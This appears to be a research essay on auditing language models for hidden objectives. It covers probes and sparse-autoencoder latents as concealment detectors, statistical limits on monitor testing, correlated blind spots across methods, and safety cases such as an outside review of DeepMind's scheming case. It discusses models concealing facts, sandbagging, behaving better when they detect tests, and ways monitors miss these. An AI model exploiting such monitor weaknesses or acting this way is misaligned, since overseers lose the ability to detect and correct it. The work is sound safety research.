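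A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the natural language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Language models that read those descriptions recovered little of the information once Denamganaï had removed a shortcut that relied on knowing the right answers. The logit lens and the activation oracle did not help much either.

A description's failure to mention an influence on the model is poor evidence that there was none. The comparison between probes and text readers is somewhat uneven, because a probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to find, while the text readers weren't asked about hints. But monitors usually look for something specific, such as concealment or sabotage, and a probe trained to find it can pick up information that a general description omits.

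### Latents and probes as detectors

A sparse autoencoder's latent can also serve as a detector, and it has more in common with a linear probe than it may seem. In the simplest kind of autoencoder, a latent's strength on an activation x is

f = max(0, w·x + b)

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. An alarm that goes off when f exceeds a threshold t, with t zero or higher, goes off exactly when w·x is greater than t − b. That is a linear probe. It differs from an ordinary one only in how training chose the weights, since the autoencoder's weights serve to rebuild activations and the probe's weights serve to separate labelled examples.

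This explains why a probe usually has the advantage when there are plenty of good examples. The best direct comparisons, from 2025, give little support to the idea that a latent could do better when examples are few or misleading, because a probe may learn their quirks. In the DeepMind experiment, the probe did better even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts in the kind of text, and found no consistent benefit over simple methods.

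Shone and Dunlap's 2026 result with neurons suggests the same conclusion. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task. The company trained probes to detect the cheating in real time.

Latents are more useful before anyone has examples. If latent 20,117 turns up a dozen suspicious conversations, reviewers can confirm which of them contain concealment, look for more, and train a probe on the result. They then no longer need the label. If the latent is a better detector than the probe, the auditor can keep w, b and t and discard the rest of the catalogue. With a TopK autoencoder, the auditor has to keep the whole encoder, because whether a latent is active depends on how strong the others are.

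### Building a monitor that survives relabelling

A monitor can survive a change of labels if its definition does not refer to them. For the detector on latent 20,117, this takes four steps:

1. Freeze the detector. Save its weights, the layer and tokens it reads, the rule for combining token scores into one score for a conversation, and the threshold. Record the exact version of the model.
2. Describe it by its measured hit rate and false-alarm rate, and say which conversations these came from.
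3. Keep the test conversations fixed, and don't use them to train the detector or choose its threshold.
4. Repeat the test whenever the model changes.

Anthropic already uses a monitor with a description of this kind, although it isn't based on interpretability. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each of its conversations for possible harm right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

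The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the classifier catches 90 of every 100 harmful conversations and the self-assessment flags 78% of those, or about 70. The self-assessment might also flag none, some or all of the 10 that the classifier missed, so its real hit rate could be between 70% and 80%. A report should therefore specify who or what decided which conversations were harmful.

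### How much a test can establish

Suppose a detector flags all of 300 independent conversations that contain concealment. Its miss rate m could still be above zero. If it misses each such conversation with probability m, the chance of no misses in 300 is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95% confidence, then, the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss would raise this limit to about 1.6%.

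The calculation applies only to cases like those in the test, and planted misconduct may differ from what a model would do unprompted. The 300 conversations must also be independent. If the testers wrote 30 scenarios and made ten variants of each, the detector might catch or miss all ten variants of a scenario together. The test would then provide little more information than 30 independent conversations, and the limit would be about 9.5%.

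False alarms need a separate test, often a larger one. The hypothetical detector flagged 1 of 100 honest conversations, but its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. That would mean about 50,000 false alarms in a million conversations instead of 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 honest conversations with no flags.

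Small tests also often miss a decline in a monitor's performance. Under the rule suggested earlier, the auditor withdraws latent 20,117 if its hit rate falls below 70% on fresh transcripts. With 100 transcripts, a detector whose true rate had fallen from 80% to 70% would still pass about 55% of the time, while one whose rate had fallen to 60% would pass about 2% of the time. The auditor should decide how large a decline matters and use enough transcripts to detect it reliably.

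### New catalogues and new models

A new catalogue can't change a frozen detector's score, w·x + b, which depends only on the saved values w and b and the model's activation x. The detector's hits and false alarms on old conversations therefore stay the same.

A new model produces new activations, so a detector built for the old model may no longer work. Suppose the detector measures only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, so its weight vector is w = (1, 0). The old model might have produced (3, 0) when it concealed something, for a score of 3. If retraining moves this information to the second coordinate, the new model produces (0, 3) and the score is 0. The information is as easy to find as before, but it is now in a coordinate that the detector doesn't measure.

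It is unclear how often this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their text readers appear to work well across versions of a model with different fine-tuning, but they didn't study this carefully. A small update may do no harm, but the auditor can't assume so without testing. An unchanged monitor that reads written reasoning can also get worse if a new model writes down less of its reasoning. In self-assessment, the model is its own monitor, so replacing the model also replaces the monitor. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a more capable model should give better assessments, but the 78% was measured only on Fable 5, not on its successor.

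| What changes | Score on an old conversation | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue or its labels | Same | Update the label in the records |
| The users or their tasks | Same | Test on conversations of the new kind |
| The model | May change | Repeat the whole test |
| A text reader or its grader, if the monitor uses one | May change | Treat the result as a new detector |

Text readers need extra care in testing even when nothing changes. Anthropic's version samples its descriptions at random, so the same activation may trigger an alarm on one run and not on the next. Testers would have to run each conversation several times and report the average.

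The fixed test set is only a partial test of the detector on a new model. The auditor can replay the old conversations through the new model and check whether the detector still separates the concealing ones from the honest ones. But the new model did not write those replies, and its activations while reading another model's concealment may differ from its activations when it conceals something itself. The testers therefore also need conversations in which the new model does the concealing. If they can't get it to conceal anything, the detector's hit rate for that behaviour in the new model is unknown, and the 80% measured on the old model can't be used instead.

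## What agreement between methods is worth and what it costs

An auditor who isn't sure of a catalogue, detector or text reader can check whether a second method gives the same answer. If a sparse autoencoder and a text reader both point to concealment, the finding looks more reliable than if only one did. How much more reliable depends on whether the two methods could have failed independently. If the same fault would make both wrong, the second result adds little, however much work it took.

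### Why separate failure matters

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several methods that are at least partly independent all lead to it. If a conclusion depends on a chain of m steps, each of which goes wrong with probability p, the whole chain is sound with probability (1 − p)^m. Ten steps with a 5% error rate are therefore all sound only about 60% of the time. But if m independent routes each fail with probability p, they all fail together with probability p^m, so three routes that each fail 40% of the time all fail only about 6% of the time. A conclusion with several supports can also survive the loss of one, which is useful when a catalogue goes out of date.

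The second formula assumes independence, and scientists can easily be wrong about that. Wimsatt's main example is group selection, which is natural selection between whole groups of organisms. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, so their agreement looked like good evidence. Then Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection working in the opposite direction. When he re-examined the twelve models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that counted against group selection, such as that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five.

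Correlation measures how far two methods fall short of independence. Suppose each method misses a hidden objective with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both methods always miss the same objectives. The probability that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each method has a p = 0.2 chance of missing an objective, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 0.12 when r = 0.5. In the second case, adding a method only lowers the chance of missing the objective from 20% to 12%, because the second method has a 60% chance of missing an objective that the first has missed.

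Shared false alarms weaken positive findings in the same way. The next table assumes that 10% of models have a hidden objective, and that each method flags 80% of those models and 10% of the others.

| Result | Chance if there is an objective | Chance if there is none | Resulting probability of an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method flags the model | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Both flag it, r = 0 | 64% | 1% | 88% |
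| Both flag it, r = 0.5 | 72% | 5.5% | 59% |
| Both flag it, r = 1 | 80% | 10% | 47% |

### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers have the same problem with software for nuclear plants and railways. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) studies "multi-legged" arguments, in which separate lines of evidence, or legs, support one claim. Each leg depends on an assumption, for example that test cases resemble the demands the system will meet in use.

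In their numerical example, the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the evidence leaves 10% doubt if the assumption is true. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, the total doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so confidence in the claim is 81%. More tests of the same kind can shrink only the first term, so this leg alone cannot give more than 90% confidence.

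With a second leg of the same strength, the doubt is at most

0.1(1 − b) + b

where b is the probability that both assumptions are false. If b is 0.01, confidence rises to 89.1%. If b is 0.05, it rises to 85.5%. If the two assumptions always fail together, b is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%.

A second leg can add more if it is a mathematical proof that settles the claim whenever its own assumption holds. If that assumption also has a 10% chance of being false, and is independent of the test's assumption, the test and the proof together give 98.1% confidence. No catalogue or text reader can settle a claim this way, so the lower figures are a better guide for interpretability.

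An audit for hidden objectives could still combine methods that rest on different assumptions. A catalogue search assumes that the catalogue has an entry for the objective. A behavioural test assumes that the model acts in the test as it does in use. A model that recognises tests would undermine the behavioural test but not necessarily the catalogue search. But Bloomfield and Littlewood warn that learning that one assumption is false should usually lower our trust in the other, because it suggests that we don't understand the system well. They also cite a study which found that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century, although many separate groups worked on them.

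### What interpretability methods share

Stegenga and Menon use the term "ontic independence" for methods that work by different physical processes or depend on different theories, such as different kinds of microscope. These methods can still make the same errors, and the correlation formula is about whether errors occur together. Many philosophers have nonetheless assumed that ontic independence is the kind a robustness argument needs. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one defence of robustness in scientific modelling relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models can't achieve.

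Interpretability methods have many possible causes of shared error:

| What the methods share | How they could fail together |
|---|---|
| Activations from one layer | The objective is readable only at another layer |
| Text corpus | It contains too few examples of the relevant behaviour |
| Labelling model | It misreads the examples from both methods in the same way |
| Linearity | The model doesn't represent the idea as a direction |
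| Starting weights | Two text readers both guess the surrounding text and answer from that |
| Investigator | The same agent overlooks good evidence from both tools |

An interpretability method's results can depend heavily on its corpus. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) introduces HARP, a search through stored activations, to test whether trained interpretability tools do better. HARP stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. A language-model agent looks up the stored activations closest to the one under study, guesses a theme from their texts, subtracts the direction for that theme, and searches again. HARP at first did poorly on summaries of US Congress bills because few of the stored documents were legal ones, and adding a small set of legal documents largely fixed this. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original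 documents might have had the same gap, in which case neither method would have revealed it to the auditor.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tried three methods on 20 models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. An activation oracle guessed the word or something close to it 80% of the time, HARP 73%, and a sparse autoencoder 51%. HARP needed only one lookup per guess, so they conclude that the oracle also succeeds at this task largely through retrieval. An auditor who wants to combine the methods has more need to know whether they fail on the same cases, which these averages don't show. If the failures were independent, all three methods would fail on 0.20 × 0.27 × 0.49, or about 2.6%, of attempts. If the other two also failed whenever the oracle did, all three would fail on 20%.

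### Estimating shared misses

Models with planted objectives provide a way to measure r. Suppose two methods each miss 20 of 100 planted objectives, and 12 of these are the same. Then

r = (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

A hundred objectives is a small sample for estimating this correlation. Even if we knew the 20% miss rates exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the share that both methods miss would run from about 6% to 20%. The correlation could then be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.

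Misses can be correlated even if the methods have no common fault, because some objectives are harder for every method. Suppose each of two methods misses 5% of easy objectives and 35% of hard ones, and half the objectives are hard. Each method's average miss rate is 20%. If the misses are independent within each group, both methods miss the same (0.05² + 0.35²)/2, or 6.25%, of objectives, a correlation of r = 0.14. If real objectives are mostly hard, the miss rate for the pair will be closer to 12%. An auditor should therefore count shared misses separately for each type of objective.

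Methods can also miss the same things because of the investigator using them. In the hardest group of AuditBench models, no tool did much better than ordinary chat. The tools may share blind spots, but the same agent used all of them, so the agent may also have failed to use the evidence they produced. Repeating some audits with a different agent, or with people, would help separate these explanations.

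### Controls with random networks

Auditors can measure shared false alarms only in systems where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons.

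The paper describes an equivalent test on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. A probe on its activations still distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods. Because several methods can produce findings in a network that has learned nothing, their agreement about a trained network is weaker evidence than it seems.

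Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had another model label 100 latents from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with larger models, these labels scored about as well as labels for the trained model. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

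The labels for a random network's latents may well be accurate, because the network still passes on information about its input. A latent can respond to a particular word and have a label that correctly names that word. Heap and colleagues found that latents from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. If the invented latent 20,117, "conceals information from the user", had a close counterpart in a randomised copy of the assistant, it would probably be responding to words such as "secret" or "fee", and the random control would cast doubt on the claim that it tracks concealment.

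Researchers can also randomise the tool instead of the network. Korznikov and colleagues built detectors from five latents each. Detectors from autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored only 3–8% lower than those from fully trained autoencoders. If such a detector agrees with a second method, that is little evidence that the autoencoder has learned the model's own units. Checking whether latents reappear across seeds is a better test here, since it separated trained from random GPT-2 when label scores did not.

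A fully random network is a crude control for a hidden objective, because it can't hold a conversation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other controls that are easy to build, including resetting a single block of the network, rotating its activations at random, and using a partly trained version of the model. For an audit, the best control may be a version saved before the suspicious stage of training. That version can already write fluently, so if two methods find the same "hidden objective" in it, either the model acquired the objective earlier than the auditor thought or both methods produced a false positive.

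### Raising a concern and dismissing one

Auditors with several methods need a rule for combining the results. The table below compares three rules for three methods, each with an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. In the correlated columns, all three methods give the same result half the time and are otherwise independent, so the correlation between any two is 0.5.

| Flag a case if | Detection, independent | False alarms, independent | Detection, r = 0.5 | False alarms, r = 0.5 |
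|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods flag it | 51% | 0.1% | 66% | 5% |
| At least two flag it | 90% | 2.8% | 85% | 6% |
| Any one flags it | 99% | 27% | 90% | 19% |

Suppose auditors have 1,000 leads, of which 50 are genuine, and use three independent methods to flag them. If reviewers investigate every lead flagged by at least one method, they have about 307 to check and miss, on average, less than one genuine lead. If they investigate only the leads flagged by all three, they have about 27 to check, nearly all genuine, but miss 24 other genuine leads.

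An auditor should investigate a concern if even one method flags it, and dismiss it only if none does, because investigating only commits the auditor to further tests, while dismissing ends the search. Requiring methods to agree before anyone investigates is a mistake, because each additional method then makes it easier to miss a real problem.

Even when nothing is flagged, the auditor has to consider that all the methods may have missed a genuine lead. In this example, about 0.06% of unflagged leads are genuine if the methods are independent, and about 0.7% are if their correlation is 0.5. A report that dismisses a concern should therefore give the rate at which all the methods miss the same planted objective, as well as each method's own miss rate.

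The rule also has to suit the number of cases. Accepting a flag from any one method would be reasonable for a few hundred leads, but it would produce about 270,000 false alarms in a million honest conversations. A monitor could run one detector that takes little compute on every conversation, with a higher threshold, and apply the other methods only to what it flags, but this would miss any case that the first detector missed.

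### What a second method costs

Published figures for computing costs are patchy. Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, express the cost of training autoencoders on GPT-4's activations as a fraction C of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. Their budgets range from around a billionth to around a hundred-thousandth. The lowest reconstruction error they could reach with a given budget follows the curve

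L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Training a single autoencoder takes little compute compared with training the model, but large increases in that compute lower the error only modestly. Raising the budget a hundredfold, from a ten-millionth of the model's training compute to a hundred-thousandth, lowers the error from about 0.31 to 0.24. Auditors may also need autoencoders for many layers and several seeds, which multiplies the compute. The 96 GPT-2 runs described earlier used a billion tokens each, or 96 billion in total.

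A natural language autoencoder can require much more computation, because both of its halves are built from copies of the model under study. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a related method and asks readers for computing power to test it on a model with 7 billion parameters, the size of the smallest natural language autoencoder released so far. The activation oracles that Bauer and colleagues compared needed only 50 million tokens of training each. HARP needs no training and stores 26 million activations, while the autoencoder it was compared with used roughly one billion. However, answering each question with HARP takes more computation, because an agent has to make several searches.

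Labelling a catalogue of a million latents, at 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent, also requires reading about 1.3 billion tokens before anyone scores the labels. Auditors can reuse labels after a new run if they can match the new latents to the old ones, as Song and colleagues suggest, and matching within one layer takes fairly little compute. But cosine similarity can't compare a latent with a sentence from a text reader, so a person or another model has to judge whether they mean the same thing, and may be wrong.

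Investigators' time could cost more than the computation. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code on the Paris RER railway took 100 person-years. That figure covers the whole safety effort, not just a second opinion, and a language-model audit is a different kind of work. But it gives an idea of how expensive it can be to establish confidence in a system whose failure would be serious.

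Some methods also require access that an outside auditor may not have. Anyone who can query a model can run black-box tests, and recorded activations are enough to train a sparse autoencoder, but training a text reader from a copy of the model requires its weights. The company could do this work for the auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the company for both lines of evidence. If the second method takes three weeks to train and test, the company has to start it early or delay the release. If it starts early, later training may change the model enough that the test has to be repeated.

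Requiring agreement can also lead auditors to reject true findings. In the reward-model audit described earlier, the text reader helped agents discover the motive, while the sparse autoencoder had latents only for separate habits. An auditor who accepted only what both methods found would have rejected the correct answer.

A less accurate method can be a more useful second check than a more accurate one if its misses overlap less with those of the first method. Suppose the first method misses 20% of objectives. Adding a second method that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.9 between their misses, leaves 18.4% undetected. Adding one that misses 40%, but independently of the first, leaves only 8%. Before running a full second analysis, an auditor could test both candidates on a few dozen planted objectives to see which finds more of those the first method missed.

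### Pooling runs and repeating questions

Two techniques provide some of the benefits of a second method with less effort. The first is to pool latents from several seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did when they built dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of many runs. After pooling, further training took about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each original run. The pooled dictionary's average label score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary autoencoder, but it did slightly worse on two other benchmarks, which measure how well one can change a chosen concept through its latents. Even pools from as few as four runs consisted mostly of latents that recurred often.

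Pooling reduces the influence of the random seed. But all these runs used the same layer, text and type of autoencoder, so a concept that the text doesn't cover would probably be missing from every run. Pooling by recurrence also discards rare latents, as any filter for stability does.

The second technique, consensus sampling, is to ask a text reader the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the attempts agree. Bauer and colleagues tested this with an activation oracle that had to name a model's secret word. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten samples and required at least eight to agree, they kept answers for 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those were right. Per 100 cases, that is about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with about 47 right and 53 wrong without the filter. Consensus sampling is useful for deciding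 which individual claims to trust, but it discards more than half of the right answers.

Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can't correct an error it makes every time. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question. In a test for sycophancy, one such oracle was right only half the time, although the relative probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" contained useful information. That oracle might answer "No" all ten times it was asked whether the assistant was concealing anything, and an auditor who treated those answers as independent evidence would dismiss the concern with far too much confidence.

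## Building a safety argument that can outlast a catalogue

Repeated runs, second methods and planted objectives produce evidence about a model, but a company deciding whether to release it also needs an argument connecting that evidence to a claim about safety. If one step of the argument assumes a catalogue's labels are right, the argument can fail when a new catalogue appears, even if every measurement behind it was sound. Developers can avoid much of this by claiming less and writing down what each step assumes.

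### What safety cases need from interpretability

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that interpretability could help with safety cases "if thorough enough". It adds that researchers are still trying to develop techniques that scale to large systems and find flaws better than black-box methods do.

In 2024 Roger Grosse published one of the more specific proposals on Anthropic's blog, three sketches of safety cases for future models that might be able to sabotage their developers' work. One relied on mechanistic interpretability, one on control measures and one on an analysis of incentives. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about them, quotes Grosse's warning that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

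The interpretability sketch depends on "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If these are active more than a few times in deployment, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises the question of how to find such features. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and a feature of high concern should almost never occur in a model that is fit to release. Researchers could look for it in an earlier version of the model, in harmful transcripts that the model did not write, or in a model they have steered to misbehave, but they would have to hope that the feature works the same way in the released model.

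A defender of the sketch could accept that this is an open problem and suggest that a rule about circuits or combinations of features might work better. For example, an alarm could go off when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for attributing thoughts to a fictional character are not.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives interpretability a smaller role. The sketch concerns a model that learns honesty through debates in which human judges decide who wins. The argument fails if the model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues expect that ruling this out will take new white-box techniques. They also suggest adding a separate argument based on the model's internals, because several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws.

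Few safety cases contain any evidence of this kind. For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified the evidence in 112 studies and seven supplementary papers. They found that six studies explicitly used mechanistic evidence, and they inferred it in four more, while 42 explicitly used empirical evidence, such as tests and red-teaming. The mechanistic category also includes verifying parts of a system, so the number that used interpretability may be lower. However, the search ended in August 2025, and some of the studies are not about AI.

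Lee and colleagues also found that at most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a similar criticism from safety engineering. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. Work on frontier AI has mostly treated the safety case as a justification written at deployment, which risks "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. A case that relies on a feature catalogue needs continued revision more than most, because the catalogue may change while the model stays the same.

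### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It concerns internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them.
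2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, as shown by its results on a set of test tasks.

If both are true, the model cannot cause severe harm even if it is misaligned.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined this argument with little help from DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its logic, traced routes to harm, assessed the test results and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence doesn't justify the conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write their own safety case. Many of their doubts came up in the first reading, which suggests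 that even a short outside review is worthwhile.

The reviewers called the first premise "Theory 1" and looked for counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls, not stealth.

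These examples count against the claim as DeepMind worded it, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that DeepMind mostly argues for, because neither case involved scheming. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm of $1 billion or more than 100 deaths.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness measured the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. The reviewers judged that the results moderately confirmed that the model does badly on these tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

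They then wrote three counter-cases:

- The evaluations cannot show that the model lacks the abilities in question. It might have underperformed on purpose, for example, and DeepMind did nothing to rule this out.
- The case relies on human oversight without specifying it. AI systems can work faster than people can check, and in one of DeepMind's own tests models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.
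- The case covers only the product. It offers no assurance about how DeepMind controls changes to the model, protects its tests from tampering or keeps commercial pressure from weakening its safeguards.

The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one. DeepMind had been open about weaknesses and had already identified ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' list. Timing is a practical problem for anyone who wants to repeat the review, because it took three months and DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors of the model within four months.

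### Why behavioural tests were not enough

The first counter-case includes three arguments against relying on behavioural tests alone, however good they are.

The reviewers note that safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent tests without a failure, by the formula used earlier for a detector's miss rate. Tests also become outdated, because a sufficiently stealthy model could defeat the tests for stealth.

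The same behaviour can also fit two explanations. A model that leaves a configuration file alone may not have realised that changing it would help, or it may have realised and chosen not to. The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not use interpretability to check which explanation was right.

DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests alone are enough to support such a claim. Engineers in other industries combine them with formal analysis, operating experience, design rationale and independent assessment.

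Interpretability could help with the second and third of these problems, but not much with the first. A detector's hit rate comes from a limited number of tests, so it can't support a figure like one in a billion either. The third problem also applies to feature catalogues, so a developer who cites one has to argue that this kind of evidence can support the conclusion.

### Theories that an argument borrows

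The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which accommodates such arguments. In Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the sub-claims in each reasoning step should eventually entail the claim above them. Where they don't, the writer adds a side claim to close the gap. A theory or model that supports a step should have an explicit account separate from the main case.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate this with a hypothetical case about cyberattacks. One step goes from the claim that no new type of attack has caused more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection to the claim that no new type of AI-enabled attack will do so. They call this step a substitution because it replaces a claim about something measured with a more useful claim. The side claim that permits the substitution cites an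 outside theory about how past attacks predict future ones. The main argument has to show that this theory is appropriate and that the writer has applied it correctly.

The claim that a catalogue's features are the model's real units is a theory. Under this theory, a developer can conclude from an inactive latent that the model did not do what the latent's label describes. To rely on that inference, the developer would have to argue that the theory holds for the particular model, catalogue and latent. The evidence so far does not justify assuming this in general, because latents can change with the seed, the dictionary size and the method.

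Assurance 2.0 distinguishes three kinds of defeater, and all three could apply to the argument that a model was honest because its "deception" latent stayed inactive. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim directly, for example with a transcript in which the model deceives someone. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example by showing that the logging software dropped some tokens. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. A new catalogue that splits "deception" into five latents is an undercutting defeater, because the old latent was inactive, but that may no longer mean that the model was honest.

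One doubtful theory can limit confidence in the whole safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that if a fragment of the argument has seven independent parts, all of them necessary, 95% confidence in its conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If six parts were certain and the seventh was a theory with a 60% chance of being true, the argument could not give more than 60% confidence, and more test conversations would not raise that limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues warn that such numbers are hard to justify, and in an earlier survey that they cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of quantifying confidence. The calculation can still show which part to work on.

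### One argument written twice

In this invented example, a company wants to release a sales assistant, and the first draft of its safety argument relies on a latent labelled "deception".

| Part | First version |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant has no hidden objective that leads it to deceive customers |
| Evidence | The "deception" latent was silent in all 20,000 test conversations |
| Side claim | This latent is active whenever the assistant deceives someone |
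| Theory | The catalogue's features are the model's real units, and this label is correct |

Only the evidence would still hold under a new catalogue. The side claim is doubtful even under the current one, because latents with such labels stayed mostly inactive while models lied in the secret-role game described earlier.

The reviewers' question about DeepMind's tests shows how little the silence is worth. Suppose the latent would be silent 99% of the time if the assistant had no hidden objective, and 90% of the time if it had one. If we start with a 10% chance of a hidden objective, the silence lowers it to

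(0.1 × 0.90) / (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%

The company could strengthen the side claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend when a defeater succeeds. It would then have to measure how often a saved detector is active when the assistant conceals something. That measurement can support a different argument that doesn't depend on the theory about real units.

| Part | Second version | What depends on a label |
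|---|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, this version of the assistant will conceal an important fact in fewer than 1% of sales conversations, and the detector will miss fewer than 0.25% | Nothing |
| Behavioural audit | Graders found concealment in 2 of 1,000 test conversations | Nothing, because the graders used a written definition |
| Intervention | After subtracting a saved vector for test awareness, they found it in 4 of 1,000; random vectors gave 1 to 5 | Not the rates, but the reading that the assistant was less aware of being tested |
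| Frozen detector | It flagged 240 of 300 concealing conversations and 3 of 3,000 honest ones | Only the lead, because a label suggested which direction to try |
| Side claim | Real sales conversations resemble the tests | Nothing, but it needs its own evidence |

The 0.25% combines two measurements. With 4 cases in 1,000, the 95% upper limit on the rate of concealment is about 0.9%, which the company rounds up to 1%. The detector caught 240 of 300 cases, which puts the lower limit on its hit rate at about 76%, so it misses at most 24%. Undetected concealment therefore occurs in at most 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.24% of conversations, just under the 0.25% figure. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure holds with at least 90% confidence, provided that the tests resemble real use.

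The argument includes the intervention because the assistant, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, may behave better when it recognises a test. The company still has to show that subtracting the vector reduces the assistant's awareness of being tested, for example by checking that it then mentions tests less often. This would support a claim about the intervention's effect on the assistant under these conditions, but wouldn't show how the assistant recognises tests.

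The detector result also has a weakness. An assistant that rarely conceals anything won't supply 300 examples, so the testers would have to instruct it to conceal facts, and this instructed concealment may not resemble what it does unprompted. This is a serious doubt about the side claim, and it doesn't depend on whether the labels change.

### Defeaters, triggers and safeguards

The second version still has defeaters. For each one, the company should decide before release how to test it, what result would trigger a review, and how to protect customers until the review is over.

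| Defeater | Test | Trigger for review | Safeguard meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new decomposition disagrees | Grade conversations that the new catalogue points to and the detector ignored | Graders confirm a kind of concealment missing from the test set | Run the old and new detectors together |
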